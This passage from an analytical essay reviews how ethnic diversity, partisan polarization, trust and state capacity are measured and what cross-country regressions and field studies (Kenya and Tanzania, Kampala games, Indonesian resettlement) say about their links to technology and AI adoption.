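These measures also leave out income gaps between groups. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray first designed their polarization measure for income, and it multiplies the sizes of each pair of groups by the difference in their incomes. To apply it to ethnic groups, researchers set every difference to 1, mostly because they had no data on how far apart the groups were. A country whose two halves earn the same therefore gets the same score as one where one half earns ten times as much as the other. In *Economic versus Cultural Differences* (2010), Kate Baldwin and John Huber measured income differences between ethnic groups in 46 countries. They found that larger differences went with poorer public services, while fractionalization showed no such link. If AI shifts income from some groups to others, their measure would be more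 useful than one based only on group sizes. *Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (2022) describes newer measures of which groups dominate and which are shut out.

Most datasets give each country a single score, which ignores changes in its population over time. PRIO's *Ethnic, Linguistic, and Religious Fractionalization Data*, an older collection from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, covers 1945 to 1994 but fills in missing years by interpolation, on the grounds that group shares hardly change. Drazanova (2020) produced a yearly index for 162 countries from 1945 to 2013, which shows more change than PRIO assumed. Writing for the Migration Policy Centre, she notes that Britain and the Netherlands had similar scores in 2013 but that Dutch diversity had grown much faster since 1949. Finland's score hardly changed, while Czechia and Slovakia are both far more homogeneous than Czechoslovakia was.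 QoG's *Historical Index of Ethnic Fractionalization*, the entry for her index in a Swedish data collection, shows no update since 2019.

Reverse causation is less likely when a measure changes slowly, but such a measure cannot explain why a country's politics got much worse within a decade, which is what people usually want to know about the United States.

### Partisan polarization

*Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States* (Kleinfeld, 2023) separates ideological polarization, which is disagreement over policy, from affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's members.

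Researchers usually use votes to measure how divided politicians are. They place legislators along a line so that those who vote alike are close together, then measure the distance between the average members of the two parties. The result depends on which issues come to a vote. If party leaders hold back every bill that would split their own side, the parties will look further apart than they are. A disagreement within one party over AI would not show up in the measure until legislators voted on it.

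Researchers usually measure affective polarization among voters with a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researcher subtracts the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 20 has a gap of 55. The country's score is the average gap. Researchers must decide how to treat people with no party, and Kleinfeld reports that 41 percent of Americans are independents.

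The United States looks very different on each measure. According to Kleinfeld, its politicians are highly polarized on policy, with little overlap between the parties, and have been moving apart for decades. Its voters agree on more than they think. They increasingly dislike the other party, but not much more than voters in many European countries do. The political scientist Jennifer McCoy studies whether politics has collapsed into two camps that see each other as a threat. She finds that the United States has been "perniciously polarized" in this sense for longer than any other established democracy.

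The distance between legislators is probably the most relevant of these measures for any policy that needs a law. How people feel about the other party may predict little about how they act. Kleinfeld describes experiments that made people warmer towards the other party, at least for a while, but no less willing to support their own party when it broke democratic rules.

Ethnic indices do not capture all of this, since two people from the same ethnic group can support rival parties. Using party shares in the formula would not help much, because two parties with half the voters each would give F = 0.50 whether they cooperated in government or tried to jail each other's leaders.

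Ethnic fractionalization scores have the same problem. Posner notes that Sri Lanka and Switzerland score nearly the same in the Soviet data, though Sri Lanka's civil war had killed more than 60,000 people by the time he wrote and the Swiss language groups have never fought one another. *Measuring Ethnic Voting* (Huber 2012) comes closer to linking ethnic and partisan division by measuring how strongly ethnic identity determines people's votes. Its measures would detect parties that are in effect ethnic blocs, but not hatred between parties whose supporters have the same ethnic mix.

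### Trust

A country's trust score is usually the percentage of World Values Survey respondents who say that "most people can be trusted". Interviewers have asked this question in many countries for decades, so the answers are easy to compare. But the comparison is valid only if respondents everywhere take "most people" to mean the same kinds of people.

In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel examined whom survey respondents have in mind when asked whether "most people" can be trusted. World Values Survey interviewers had also asked people in 51 countries how much they trusted their family, neighbours and acquaintances, as well as people they were meeting for the first time or who had another religion or nationality. If answers about "most people" correlate more strongly with trust in acquaintances than with trust in strangers,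 respondents are probably thinking mainly of people they know.

In 41 of the 51 countries, answers to the trust question mostly reflected trust in outsiders, which is what the question is supposed to measure. But the circle of people respondents had in mind was considerably narrower in Confucian countries, including China, and wider in rich countries. Adjusting for the width of this circle moved some countries a long way in the trust ranking.

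This matters a great deal for China, where the share of trusting answers is close to that of the Nordic countries. Taken literally, that figure would make China one of the most cohesive large countries in the world. If many Chinese respondents are thinking of people they know, the figure is much weaker evidence that strangers will cooperate.

Fear is another reason to doubt survey answers in authoritarian states. Researchers can detect its effect with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a few harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive one, though no individual has revealed whether they do. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*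 (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when they asked directly, and between about 50 and 70 percent in list experiments.

That is strong evidence against taking Chinese figures for trust in government at face value. It is weaker evidence against the figures for generalized trust, because a question about "most people" does not mention the party, so an honest answer is less risky. The more serious problem with that question is the narrow circle of people respondents have in mind.

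### State capacity

The simplest measure of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of national income. Taxing people is difficult, so a state that does it well can probably do other difficult things, and the figures go back a long way. But the share also depends on how much a government wants to collect. Britain's rose to 36 percent during the Napoleonic Wars, partly because administration improved and partly because the country feared invasion. Today France collects more than 40 percent of its GDP in taxes and Ireland a little over 20. That gap doesn't show that Ireland is much worse at collecting taxes, because multinational companies' profits inflate its GDP and so lower the share.

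Ratings are meant to capture competence more directly. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, control of corruption, political stability, and voice and accountability. The scores cover 214 economies and combine 35 sources, all of which record perceptions of government (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Government effectiveness is the closest of the six to state capacity. An average of all six also reflects whether elections are free, which lowers China's score for a reason other than weak state capacity.

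The World Bank revised the method in 2025. Earlier editions held the world average constant, so a country's score could rise only if it improved relative to the others. The new method lets the average change and puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The World Bank also recalculated scores for earlier years, so two studies of the same country and year may use different numbers depending on when the data were downloaded.

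The main criticism of ratings is that they partly measure income or recent success. People who see a rich country or a booming economy may assume that its government must be good. Averaging many sources cancels out their errors only if those errors are independent. If each of the 35 sources is typically off by 10 points, the average is typically off by only 1.7 points when the errors are unrelated, but by about 7 when they have a correlation of 0.5 because the same boom influenced every source.

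Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank made this criticism in *Growth and Governance* (2007), and the indicators' creators disputed it. Kaufmann and Kraay still treat correlated errors as one of the method's key issues. The problem could easily arise in research on AI. If experts rate China's bureaucracy more highly because Chinese companies build good models, a study will find that capable governments have successful AI industries, but this will be very weak evidence that state capacity matters because the ratings already reflect the industry's success.

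*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides state capacity into extractive, coercive and administrative parts. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* describes these as the ability to raise taxes, maintain order and provide public goods. Hanson and Sigman's method treats capacity as a hidden quantity that affects many visible indicators, much as a student's ability affects marks in several exams. It estimates how closely each indicator follows the hidden quantity and gives more weight to those that follow it well. Their *State Capacity Dataset* lists the 21 indicators. The estimates cover 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, according to Our World in Data's *State capacity*.

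Combining indicators reduces the damage from any one bad source, but it cannot remove a bias that many of them share. The choice of indicators can also make an argument circular. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) notes that scholars often infer capacity from results. One prominent measure uses vaccination rates as a sign of administrative ability and low violent crime as a sign of coercive ability. If a study used that measure to explain why some countries vaccinated people faster in a pandemic, vaccination would be part of both the explanation and the outcome. Hanson and Sigman's series also ends in 2015, before governments had much to do with advanced AI, and a single figure for a whole state cannot show whether its government employs anyone who understands the technology.

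### How the rankings change

The table gives Alesina and colleagues' fractionalization scores for the United States, China, India and seven EU members, with each country's rank among the ten in brackets (1 is the most diverse). Researchers still use these scores, but the ethnic data date from 1990 to 2001 and don't reflect migration since then.

India ranks first by language but seventh by religion, while Belgium ranks first by ethnicity and ninth by religion. The Netherlands has almost the same ethnic score as France, but its language score is more than four times as high, probably because the language source lists separately some varieties that the ethnic source combines as Dutch. China looks fairly uniform by ethnicity and language, but it scores slightly higher than Germany on religion, even though repression can hide minority faiths.

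The European Union has no score because the dataset lists countries. If each member state counted as one group, the EU would score about 0.9 on today's population shares, close to Uganda. That figure is at least as defensible as some others in use, since member states bargain as blocs in Brussels, but the EU would score as far more divided than the United States because of how the groups were defined.

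| Country | Year of ethnic data | Ethnicity | Language | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2000 | 0.49 (2) | 0.25 (5) | 0.82 (1) |
| China | 1990 | 0.15 (6) | 0.13 (8) | 0.66 (3) |
| India | 2000 | 0.42 (3) | 0.81 (1) | 0.33 (7) |
| Belgium | 2001 | 0.56 (1) | 0.54 (2) | 0.21 (9) |
| France | 1999 | 0.10 (9) | 0.12 (9) | 0.40 (6) |
| Germany | 1997 | 0.17 (5) | 0.16 (7) | 0.66 (4) |
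| Netherlands | 1995 | 0.11 (8) | 0.51 (3) | 0.72 (2) |
| Poland | 1998 | 0.12 (7) | 0.05 (10) | 0.17 (10) |
| Spain | 1991 | 0.42 (4) | 0.41 (4) | 0.45 (5) |
| Sweden | 1998 | 0.06 (10) | 0.20 (6) | 0.23 (8) |

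## Cross-country statistics on technology adoption

Much of the statistical case that division slows the spread of technology began with data on telephones. Easterly and Levine (1997), in *Africa's Growth Tragedy*, argued that ethnic diversity leads countries to choose worse policies. They thought it explained a significant part of sub-Saharan Africa's low schooling, weak financial systems and poor infrastructure (measured by telephones per worker).

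They used regression, which fits a line through the data for many countries. The slope of the line, or coefficient, is the average change in the outcome when fractionalization rises from 0 to 1. Millrine and Vujić (2017), in *Revisiting Easterly and Levine (1997)*, reproduce the original figures for telephones, which cover between 82 and 103 countries in each decade from the 1960s to the 1980s. The coefficient for the logarithm of telephones per 1,000 workers is −3.07. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so a completely fractionalized country would have e^−3.07, or about 0.05, times as many telephones per worker as a homogeneous one. A country that scored 0.7 would have about a fifth as many as one that scored 0.2. The gap in schooling is smaller but still large. If people in a homogeneous country averaged six years of school, people in a completely fractionalized one would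 average about 1.6.

Effects this large are suspicious. The regressions included no variable other than diversity, so its coefficient also reflected income, geography, colonial rule and every other difference between a country like Kenya and one like Denmark.

Alesina and colleagues repeated the analysis with their newer indices and mostly confirmed its results. Ethnically diverse countries had fewer telephones, less schooling and smaller financial systems. Complete fractionalization was associated with annual growth 1.9 percentage points lower than complete homogeneity. Differences in fractionalization could account for up to 1.77 points of the gap in annual growth between South Korea and Uganda. Over 35 years, a 1.77-point gap would make one country about 1.8 times as rich as another that started at the same level.

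The effect of diversity on growth vanished when they controlled for schooling, telephones and similar variables. They interpret this as a sign that diversity slows growth *through* those variables, but the effect would also vanish if colonial rule had caused both the diversity and the shortage of telephones.

In one of their examples, Nigeria's government spent $8 billion on the Ajaokuta steel complex, which had yet to produce a bar of steel when they wrote. The case shows that a state can buy a technology and fail to use it, though it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to ethnic rivalry and how much to the temptations of $280 billion in oil revenue.

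Religious fractionalization gave the opposite result. Religiously diverse countries had less corruption, better infrastructure and more schooling, whichever denominations they contained. Alesina and colleagues attributed this to people hiding minority faiths under repressive governments. The correlation doesn't show that religious division improves government, and the coefficients on ethnicity deserve the same caution, even though they fit a more familiar explanation.

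### What the controls remove

Millrine and Vujić reran the original regressions with a slightly different method and got nearly the same figures. They then added controls for the share of the population in ethnic groups split by national borders, whether the country had ever been a colony, and whether it was in sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. The table shows the coefficients for a move from 0 to 1 in fractionalization, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns convert results they report on a scale of 0 to 100.

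| Outcome | Original, no controls | Replication, no controls | With controls, 1960–1989 | With controls, 1960–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones per 1,000 workers (log) | −3.07 | −3.24 (0.5) | −0.1 (0.7) | −0.2 (0.6) |
| Schooling (log of 1 + years) | −0.99 | −0.85 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.2) |
| Size of financial system relative to GDP | −0.27 | −0.29 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.3) |

With the controls, the links to all three outcomes disappear in both periods. Colonial history and region are associated with the outcomes instead. In the earlier period, countries that had never been colonies had about three times as many telephones per worker as former colonies, and sub-Saharan African countries had 88 percent fewer than countries outside Africa and Latin America.

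This result refutes the original estimate for telephones but does not show that the true effect is zero. A standard error of 0.7 gives a 95 percent range of roughly −1.5 to +1.3, so a completely fractionalized country could have anywhere from about three-quarters fewer telephones than a homogeneous one to more than three times as many. The evidence against a large effect is stronger for schooling, where the original coefficient is far outside the 95 percent range.

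In the schooling results, the regional controls matter most. On the 0-to-1 scale, the coefficient starts at −0.9. It shrinks to −0.7 when Millrine and Vujić add groups split by borders, to −0.5 when they add colonial history, and to zero only when they add the two regions. The control for Africa is debatable because fractionalization and being in sub-Saharan Africa have a correlation of 0.58, and the original study set out to explain why Africa was poor. If diversity is the reason, controlling for Africa attributes diversity's effect to the region.

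A reasonable answer to that objection is that a regression with a variable for Africa can still detect an effect of diversity. If diversity keeps telephones out, the more diverse African countries should have fewer of them than the less diverse ones. Posner looked only at African countries and, as Millrine and Vujić recount, found no harmful link between the original index and any of the outcomes. His own index of politically relevant groups was linked to the black market exchange premium and the government's budget balance, neither of which is a technology. But when Alesina and colleagues controlled only for region and country size, ethnically diverse countries still had worse infrastructure ratings. That link was no longer statistically clear when they added income and legal origin. The large original effect is therefore probably wrong, but a moderate one remains possible.

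More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Researchers usually deal with omitted variables by following each country over time, so that its fixed traits cancel out. They can't do that here because these datasets give each country a single fractionalization score for the whole period. Millrine and Vujić therefore have to assume that a country's unmeasured traits are unrelated to its diversity, which is the assumption in dispute.

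A country's distance from the societies that invent things may also affect how much technology it adopts. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2011), in *Long-Term Barriers to the International Diffusion of Innovations*, measured how long ago pairs of populations last shared ancestors, using genes that have no effect on survival. They found that populations more distantly related to the one at the technological frontier adopted technologies less. They attribute this to customs and habits drifting apart over time, which makes imitation harder, and not to any population being inherently less productive. This concerns differences between countries, not division within them. But a country can be both diverse and culturally far from the inventors, so if a regression leaves out distance, its estimate of the effect of diversity may include the effect of distance.

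### Internet access

In *Internet Use and Ethnic Heterogeneity in a Cross‐Section of Countries*, Awaworyi Churchill, Okai and Posso (2016) studied 85 countries and found less internet access and use in those with more ethnic and linguistic diversity. They conclude that diversity can explain the global digital divide, and name income, infrastructure, literacy, urbanization and inequality as other determinants.

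The objection to the telephone study also applies to this 85-country study, because its listed determinants include neither region nor colonial history. Controlling for those variables removed the link to telephones. Income and literacy would capture some of the lasting effects of colonial rule, but the telephone results give good reason to doubt that they would capture all of them. An association across 85 countries is also much weaker evidence than the word "explain" implies.

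*Digital Discrimination* (2016) avoids much of this problem by comparing ethnic groups. It estimated internet coverage from network measurements and found that groups excluded from national political power had significantly less access than groups in power, only about 60 percent as much. Groups in the same country share its colonial past, region and national government, so these factors can't explain a gap between them. Excluded groups tend to be poorer and live in more remote places, but the gap remained after the study accounted for economic and geographic differences.

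These findings suggest that exclusion from power, rather than diversity itself, explains who is left offline. Ranking countries by fractionalization would therefore be misleading. A country with ten groups that all take part in government would look worse than a country with two groups, one of them excluded, even though only the second has an excluded group to leave offline, and that group could be half the population.

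### Organized losers

People who stand to lose from a technology may hold it back even in a homogeneous society. Comin and Hobijn (2006) tested this in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* with data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries from 1788 to 2001. Lobbying is hard to observe directly, especially in the nineteenth century, so they looked for a pattern that only lobbying would be likely to produce.

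In their model, producers of an old technology offer politicians money to regulate its new rival. Politicians accept if the payment is at least

2b(1 − β) + S,

where b is the value of a period in office, β reflects the chance of staying there after passing the regulation, and S is the cost of getting round courts and other checks. The 2 stands for the two later periods in which they could lose office. Suppose that b is 10, β is 0.9 and S is 3. The politicians' price is then 2 × 10 × 0.1 + 3 = 5. If the regulation would earn the old producers 6, they can afford to buy it. Better courts might raise S to 5 and the price to 7, which is more than the producers would pay. Angrier voters might cut β to 0.7 and raise the price to 9.

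Regulation that protects an older technology doesn't matter if the new one is so superior that customers would switch anyway. Institutions should therefore have more effect on technologies with a close competitor than on those without one. Comin and Hobijn put telephones, cars, trucks and mobile phones in the group with close competitors. Telephones, for example, were only moderately better than telegrams for many tasks. They put telegrams, personal computers, industrial robots and the Bessemer steel process in the other group. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older method took about two weeks to make 50 pounds. Freight railways belong in the first group only where canals could compete with them, and otherwise in the second.

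The regression controls for income, school enrolment and electricity production, and compares each technology only with itself in other countries at the same date. The main estimate is the extra effect of an institution on technologies with a close competitor. This design is much better than a simple comparison of countries. An omitted trait such as a good climate or a hard-working population might speed up all technologies, but it is difficult to see why it would help telephones more than telegrams.

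As predicted, democracy and effective courts sped up adoption more for technologies with close competitors than for others, while military rule and legislatures with greater independence from the executive slowed it more for those technologies. The result for legislatures fits poorly with the idea that good institutions all work in the same direction. Legislatures that can override an executive's veto, as the American Congress can, score highest for independence, and lobbyists have more to gain from influencing a more independent legislature.

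Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the spread of technologies with close competitors. They reach that figure by attributing the whole extra effect of institutions to lobbying, and some of their individual results are fragile. The result for courts disappears when income and schooling can also have different effects on technologies with and without close competitors. The effect of democracy falls by about half when they use only changes within countries over time. The result for independent legislatures survives that test under both of their ways of classifying technologies.

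China is not among the 23 countries, but Comin and Hobijn use its railways as an illustration. Owners of river junks, and officials who profited from shipping rice along the canals, opposed the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and would-be builders could not get permits. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain had 13 times as much, with about a nineteenth of the area and no navigable rivers to compete with trains. Spain's government was about as autocratic as China's for much of the period, which suggests autocracy alone was not the obstacle. But the comparison does not control for income or foreign pressure.

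The study does not measure ethnic diversity or trust, so it cannot show that organized opposition from those who lose from a new technology matters more than social division. Its findings can still help test explanations based on division, because if distrust between groups makes it harder to build networks or agree on standards, it should have slowed the adoption of telegrams as well as telephones.

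It is unclear which group AI would belong to. If an AI system does in minutes what used to take days, customers may switch to it regardless of the law, as they did with steel. But a well-organized profession has the motive and the means to protect itself when AI is only somewhat cheaper than a licensed professional. A country could therefore adopt AI quickly in one occupation and slowly in another without any change in its social cohesion.

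### Trust, capable states and diversity

The statistical literature on trust mostly concerns growth rather than technology. In *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997), Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies and found that a country where the share of people who trusted others was ten percentage points higher grew about 0.8 points a year faster. In *Trust and Growth* (2001), Paul Zak and Knack extended the sample to 41 countries and found that a 15-point difference in trust was associated with a difference of nearly 1 point in growth. The first estimate is hard to believe if taken literally, because it implies that a country with Norway's level of trust would grow 4 points a year faster than an otherwise similar one with Colombia's.

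In 2004, Sjoerd Beugelsdijk, Henri de Groot and Anton van Schaik tested both results by changing the control variables and the set of countries. The earlier result was fragile, while the later one held up better, mainly because it included more poor countries with very low trust. So the link depends heavily on the contrast between very distrustful countries and all the others, and is weaker evidence about the difference between, for example, Germany and the United States.

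İ. Semih Akçomak and Bas ter Weel examined technology more directly in a 2009 study of 102 European regions. They found that trust raised incomes indirectly, by increasing patenting. Regions of the European Union share many laws and institutions, so comparing them avoids some of the omitted variables that can bias comparisons between countries. But patents, which Taylor also used, measure invention rather than adoption.

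The evidence on technology is more direct for state capacity. In *ICT Use in the Developing World*, Chinn and Fairlie (2010) found that computer and internet use across 161 countries was higher where the legal system was better. Income, education, telephone density and the development of banking also mattered. Legal quality is only one part of state capacity, and much of its benefit may come from courts enforcing private contracts rather than from government technology policy.

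Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) show a strong association between the World Bank's rule of law score and an index of advanced technology across 138 countries in *Technology and Economic Development*. They warn that such correlations are not necessarily causal, but cite work by Acemoglu that offers some evidence that this one is. The index measures the share of a country's exports that comes from industries that use advanced technology intensively, so a country could score well by assembling electronics for foreign firms even if its own hospitals and offices used little of the technology.

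Separate charts of the technology index against higher education, management quality and bank credit also show a strong upward slope. Countries with good courts tend to have many graduates and large banks too. Because each chart covers only one factor, the charts show that advanced countries have many advantages, but not which of these a poorer country should acquire first.

Capacity may also determine how much harm division does. Millrine and Vujić report that a 2001 study by Easterly found that high-quality institutions largely offset the damage from ethnic diversity, and that a study by John Bluedorn found that democracy partly offset it. If so, diversity would be a much smaller problem for the United States or the European Union than for a country with weak courts. However, both studies started from the original link between diversity and poor policy, so the doubts about that link apply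 to them too.

Some kinds of diversity appear to help a country's economy. In *Birthplace Diversity and Economic Prosperity* (2016), Alberto Alesina, Johann Harnoss and Hillel Rapoport measured how varied a country's residents were by place of birth, which was largely unrelated to ethnic or linguistic fractionalization. Countries with a wider mix of immigrants tended to be more prosperous, especially when the immigrants were skilled and the country was already rich. The causation may also run the other way, because skilled people move to places that are doing well. Alesina and his coauthors tried to address this by predicting migration from factors such as the distance between countries, and the result held.

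The finding is relevant to AI because leading AI laboratories recruit researchers from many countries. A large skilled immigrant population would raise a country's fractionalization score, which would count as a disadvantage in the telephone regressions.

### AI adoption in 2026

Research has so far linked AI adoption more to income and work than to cohesion. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared countries on three measures of adoption, including Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The study tested every combination of three predictors: national income per head, the share of workers in white-collar jobs, and "exposure", or how much of a country's work consists of tasks that AI could affect.

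Exposure strongly predicted adoption when it was the only explanatory variable, with a coefficient of 204 for Microsoft's measure of adoption. When income and white-collar share were added, that coefficient fell to −12, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same happened with the other two adoption measures.

The predictors did not include trust or quality of government, but the result is a reason for caution when adding them. Even exposure, which describes the tasks that AI might take over, added almost no information beyond income and white-collar work. Trusting, well-governed countries tend to be rich and to have many office workers. A simple chart of trust against AI use would therefore very likely slope upwards, but it would be weak evidence that trust had any effect.

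*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) examined the use of generative AI at work in 35 European countries and found no simple division between richer and poorer ones. In the countries that used AI most, workers in highly exposed jobs were much more likely to use it than other workers. The correlation between a country's overall use and this gap was 0.89. In Romania and Portugal, having an exposed job made little difference to whether workers used AI. The study attributes the pattern to how digital a country's workplaces are, how much training employers provide and how mentally demanding jobs are.

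The two studies can both be right. Incomes vary far less within Europe than across the world, so income is less likely to explain differences among European countries. Employers' willingness to train people might itself depend on trust, since a firm that expects its staff to leave or be poached by rivals has little reason to pay for courses. Cohesion could plausibly matter in this way, but a separate study would have to establish that.

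### From a hundred countries to three or four

Even a correct regression can be badly wrong about a particular country, because it describes an average. In the original telephone regressions, fractionalization accounted for 21 to 23 percent of the variation between countries in the 1960s and 1970s, but only 4 percent in the 1980s. Even at 23 percent, guessing a country's telephone density from its ethnic make-up would produce errors only about 12 percent smaller than guessing the world average.

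Predictions of a country's technology adoption from its ethnic fractionalization can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, the United States had many times more telephones per worker than China. But its fractionalization score is 0.49 and China's is 0.15, so Easterly and Levine's coefficient of −3.07 implies that it should have had about a third as many as China.

The major powers also differ from the countries that most influence these results. The estimates for diversity depend largely on the contrast between sub-Saharan Africa and richer regions, and the estimates for trust depend largely on countries where hardly anyone trusts strangers. A regression usually gives each country equal weight, so Iceland and Luxembourg count as much as the United States in Comin and Hobijn's data. The European Union is not a single unit in any of these studies.

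Most of the studies are also about how fast countries adopt existing technology. Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly model countries behind the frontier, which can catch up by copying. The United States and China are building the most advanced AI systems and have nobody ahead of them to copy. Telephones per worker are also a poor indicator of how governments control risks or make agreements.

Comparing only the major powers would not help, because with four cases a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the conventional standard.

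## Natural experiments and field studies of cause

Researchers cannot randomly assign cohesion to whole nations, so they study villages, neighbours and migrants instead. These exist in large numbers, and borders or officials making rushed decisions have sometimes sorted them more or less by chance.

### Two districts and a colonial border

After independence, Tanzania tried hard to turn its many peoples into one nation through a common language (Swahili), the school curriculum and new local institutions. Kenya, across a border drawn by colonial powers, did much less. In *Tribe or Nation?*, Miguel (2004) compared two rural districts, Busia in Kenya and Meatu in Tanzania, to ask whether policy can stop ethnic diversity from harming public services. As a rough check on the difference in schooling, he counted the words "Africa" and "African" in current textbooks and found an average of 66.5 per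 book in Tanzania and 28.6 in Kenya.

Because Kenya and Tanzania differ in many ways, Miguel compared diverse communities with homogeneous ones within each district, and then compared the two gaps. In Busia, Kenya, communities of average diversity had 25 percent less local school funding than homogeneous communities. In Meatu, Tanzania, the gap was close to zero. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern for desks, with 30 percent fewer per pupil in diverse Kenyan communities and almost no difference in Tanzania. A drought that cut every Tanzanian school's funds by a third could not explain this result, because it would affect diverse and homogeneous villages alike.

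However, the same result could arise if something else made diversity more harmful in Busia. Busia gets about twice as much rain as Meatu, and the two districts have different ethnic groups with different histories. Miguel's records also begin after 1967, when the two governments had already started to diverge, so he cannot show that diversity was once equally harmful in both places. Adding more villages would still leave only one country with the policy and one without. Miguel considers whether Tanzania's 1979 victory over Uganda united the country instead, but thinks this unlikely because the war lasted only three months and the occupation that followed nearly bankrupted the state.

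A later study, *State Building in a Diverse Society* by Carlitz et al., avoids the two-country problem by studying only Tanzania. It examines Ujamaa, the socialist programme that moved rural Tanzanians into planned villages and gave their children political education. Carlitz et al. compared people by how much of the programme their area had and whether they were young enough to be affected by it. They found that people whom the programme reached still identify more with the nation, regard the state as more legitimate and marry across ethnic lines more often. They think the content of schooling is the most likely reason. The people reached also demand less democratic accountability, which could make it easier for a government to ignore warnings.

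### What neighbours do when others are watching

Neither Tanzanian study shows why diverse communities sometimes raise less money. Members of different groups may want different things or care less about one another. They may also be willing to contribute but doubt that the others will, and have no way of making them.

In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations separately. They recruited 300 randomly chosen residents of a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where services such as security and rubbish collection depended largely on voluntary contributions. The residents played games for money with randomly matched partners. The random matching meant that a difference in how people treated their own group and other groups could not simply reflect generous people mixing more with their own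 group.

In the main game, a player received ten coins worth 1,000 Ugandan shillings in all (about 60 American cents, or a day's income) and divided them between himself and two people whose pictures he saw on a screen. In some rounds they could see his picture too, and in others he stayed anonymous. The researchers called about 40 percent of players "egoists" because they always took a coin for themselves in a version with only two coins.

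| Possible reason for cooperating with one's own group | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same services | Survey about drains, rubbish and security | No consistent difference between groups |
| They care more about each other | Anonymous gifts | No favouritism |
| They work together better | Joint jigsaw puzzle | Own-group pairs solved 48%, mixed pairs 38%; chance could explain it |
| They can track each other down | Search for a stranger, given a photograph, name and parish | 43% found someone from their own group, 28% someone from another |
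| They expect each other to cooperate | Gifts in view of the recipient | Egoists gave their own group 23 to 52 shillings more |

People did not favour their own group when they were anonymous, so affection does not explain the favouritism. The selfish players treated their own group better when it could see them, which suggests that they were worried about their reputation. The evidence from the search is weaker, because a gap of 15 points among 148 searchers is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce.

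In another game, two players each chose between keeping 1,000 shillings and putting the money into a joint project. Contributions grew by half and were split equally between the players. If both contributed, each ended up with 1,500 shillings. If only one did, the contributor ended up with 750 and the partner with 1,750. Keeping the money paid 250 shillings more whatever the other player did, yet people contributed 56 percent of the time. They were about 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when paired with someone they would have taken for a member of their own group.

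When Habyarimana and colleagues added a third player who could pay to wipe out a cheat's earnings, contributions rose to 62 percent and the advantage of shared ethnicity disappeared. They had expected the threat of punishment to work better within ethnic groups. The result may mean that an outside enforcer can substitute for ethnic ties, in which case a capable state could partly make up for a lack of cohesion. However, the evidence comes from a single comparison in one neighbourhood.

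The games have other limits. Players could not punish anyone in the gift game, so the role of reputation there is inferred. They also identified one another's ethnicity correctly only about half the time, which is a reason not to treat ethnic groups as plain facts. Most importantly, the games randomized whom a player met for a few minutes, not whether he had grown up in a mixed neighbourhood, and a lifetime of contact might either reduce prejudice or harden it.

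### Many small groups or a few large ones

Indonesia came closer to randomizing the make-up of whole communities in the 1980s, when its government moved two million people of varied ethnicity into hundreds of new settlements. Officials worked quickly and migrants had little choice of destination, so chance played a large part in each village's ethnic mix. In *Unity in Diversity?*, Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019) examined how those villages turned out.

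Villages with many small ethnic groups integrated. Their residents were more likely to speak the national language at home, marry outside their group and give their children names that did not mark their ethnicity. In villages with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group and integrated less. Social capital, public goods and ethnic conflict followed a similar pattern. All of these patterns were weaker where groups lived in separate parts of the village.

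A plausible reason is that families from a small group usually have to deal with outsiders to shop, work or find a spouse, while families from a group that makes up half the village can do all of this among themselves. Indonesian was also convenient to adopt because it was not the language of the largest ethnic group. A national language that is the majority's mother tongue might meet more resistance.

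Fractionalization and polarization both measure diversity, but they had opposite effects in villages that the same government had founded in the same decade, so a regression that includes only fractionalization will tend to mix the two effects. The main threat to the finding is that people may have moved away after arriving. If those who disliked mixing left the most diverse villages, the remaining residents would look well integrated even if living there had not changed anyone's attitudes.

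### Trust inherited from ancestors

Surveys of trust in many countries go back only to about 1980, which makes it hard to see whether a country grew richer after its people became more trusting. In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) estimated earlier levels of trust from the descendants of immigrants to the United States. Parents pass some of their trust on to their children, so the trust of an American whose grandparents left Italy early in the twentieth century may partly reflect how trusting Italians were then, while that of an American whose parents left much later may partly reflect trust in Italy at that later time.

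From American survey answers, they estimated inherited trust for 24 places of origin in about 1935 and again in about 2000. Their model of a country's income per head, in simplified form, is

Y = aS + bX + C + T + e.

S is inherited trust, X stands for other things that change, such as earlier income and political institutions, C for everything permanent about the country, T for whatever affects all countries in that period, and e for the remaining error. Subtracting the 1935 equation from the one for 2000 gives

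ΔY = aΔS + bΔX + ΔT + Δe.

Fixed differences between countries in geography, legal origins and colonial history no longer affect the comparison. Growth in modern Italy is also unlikely to have caused the trust that emigrants took to America decades earlier.

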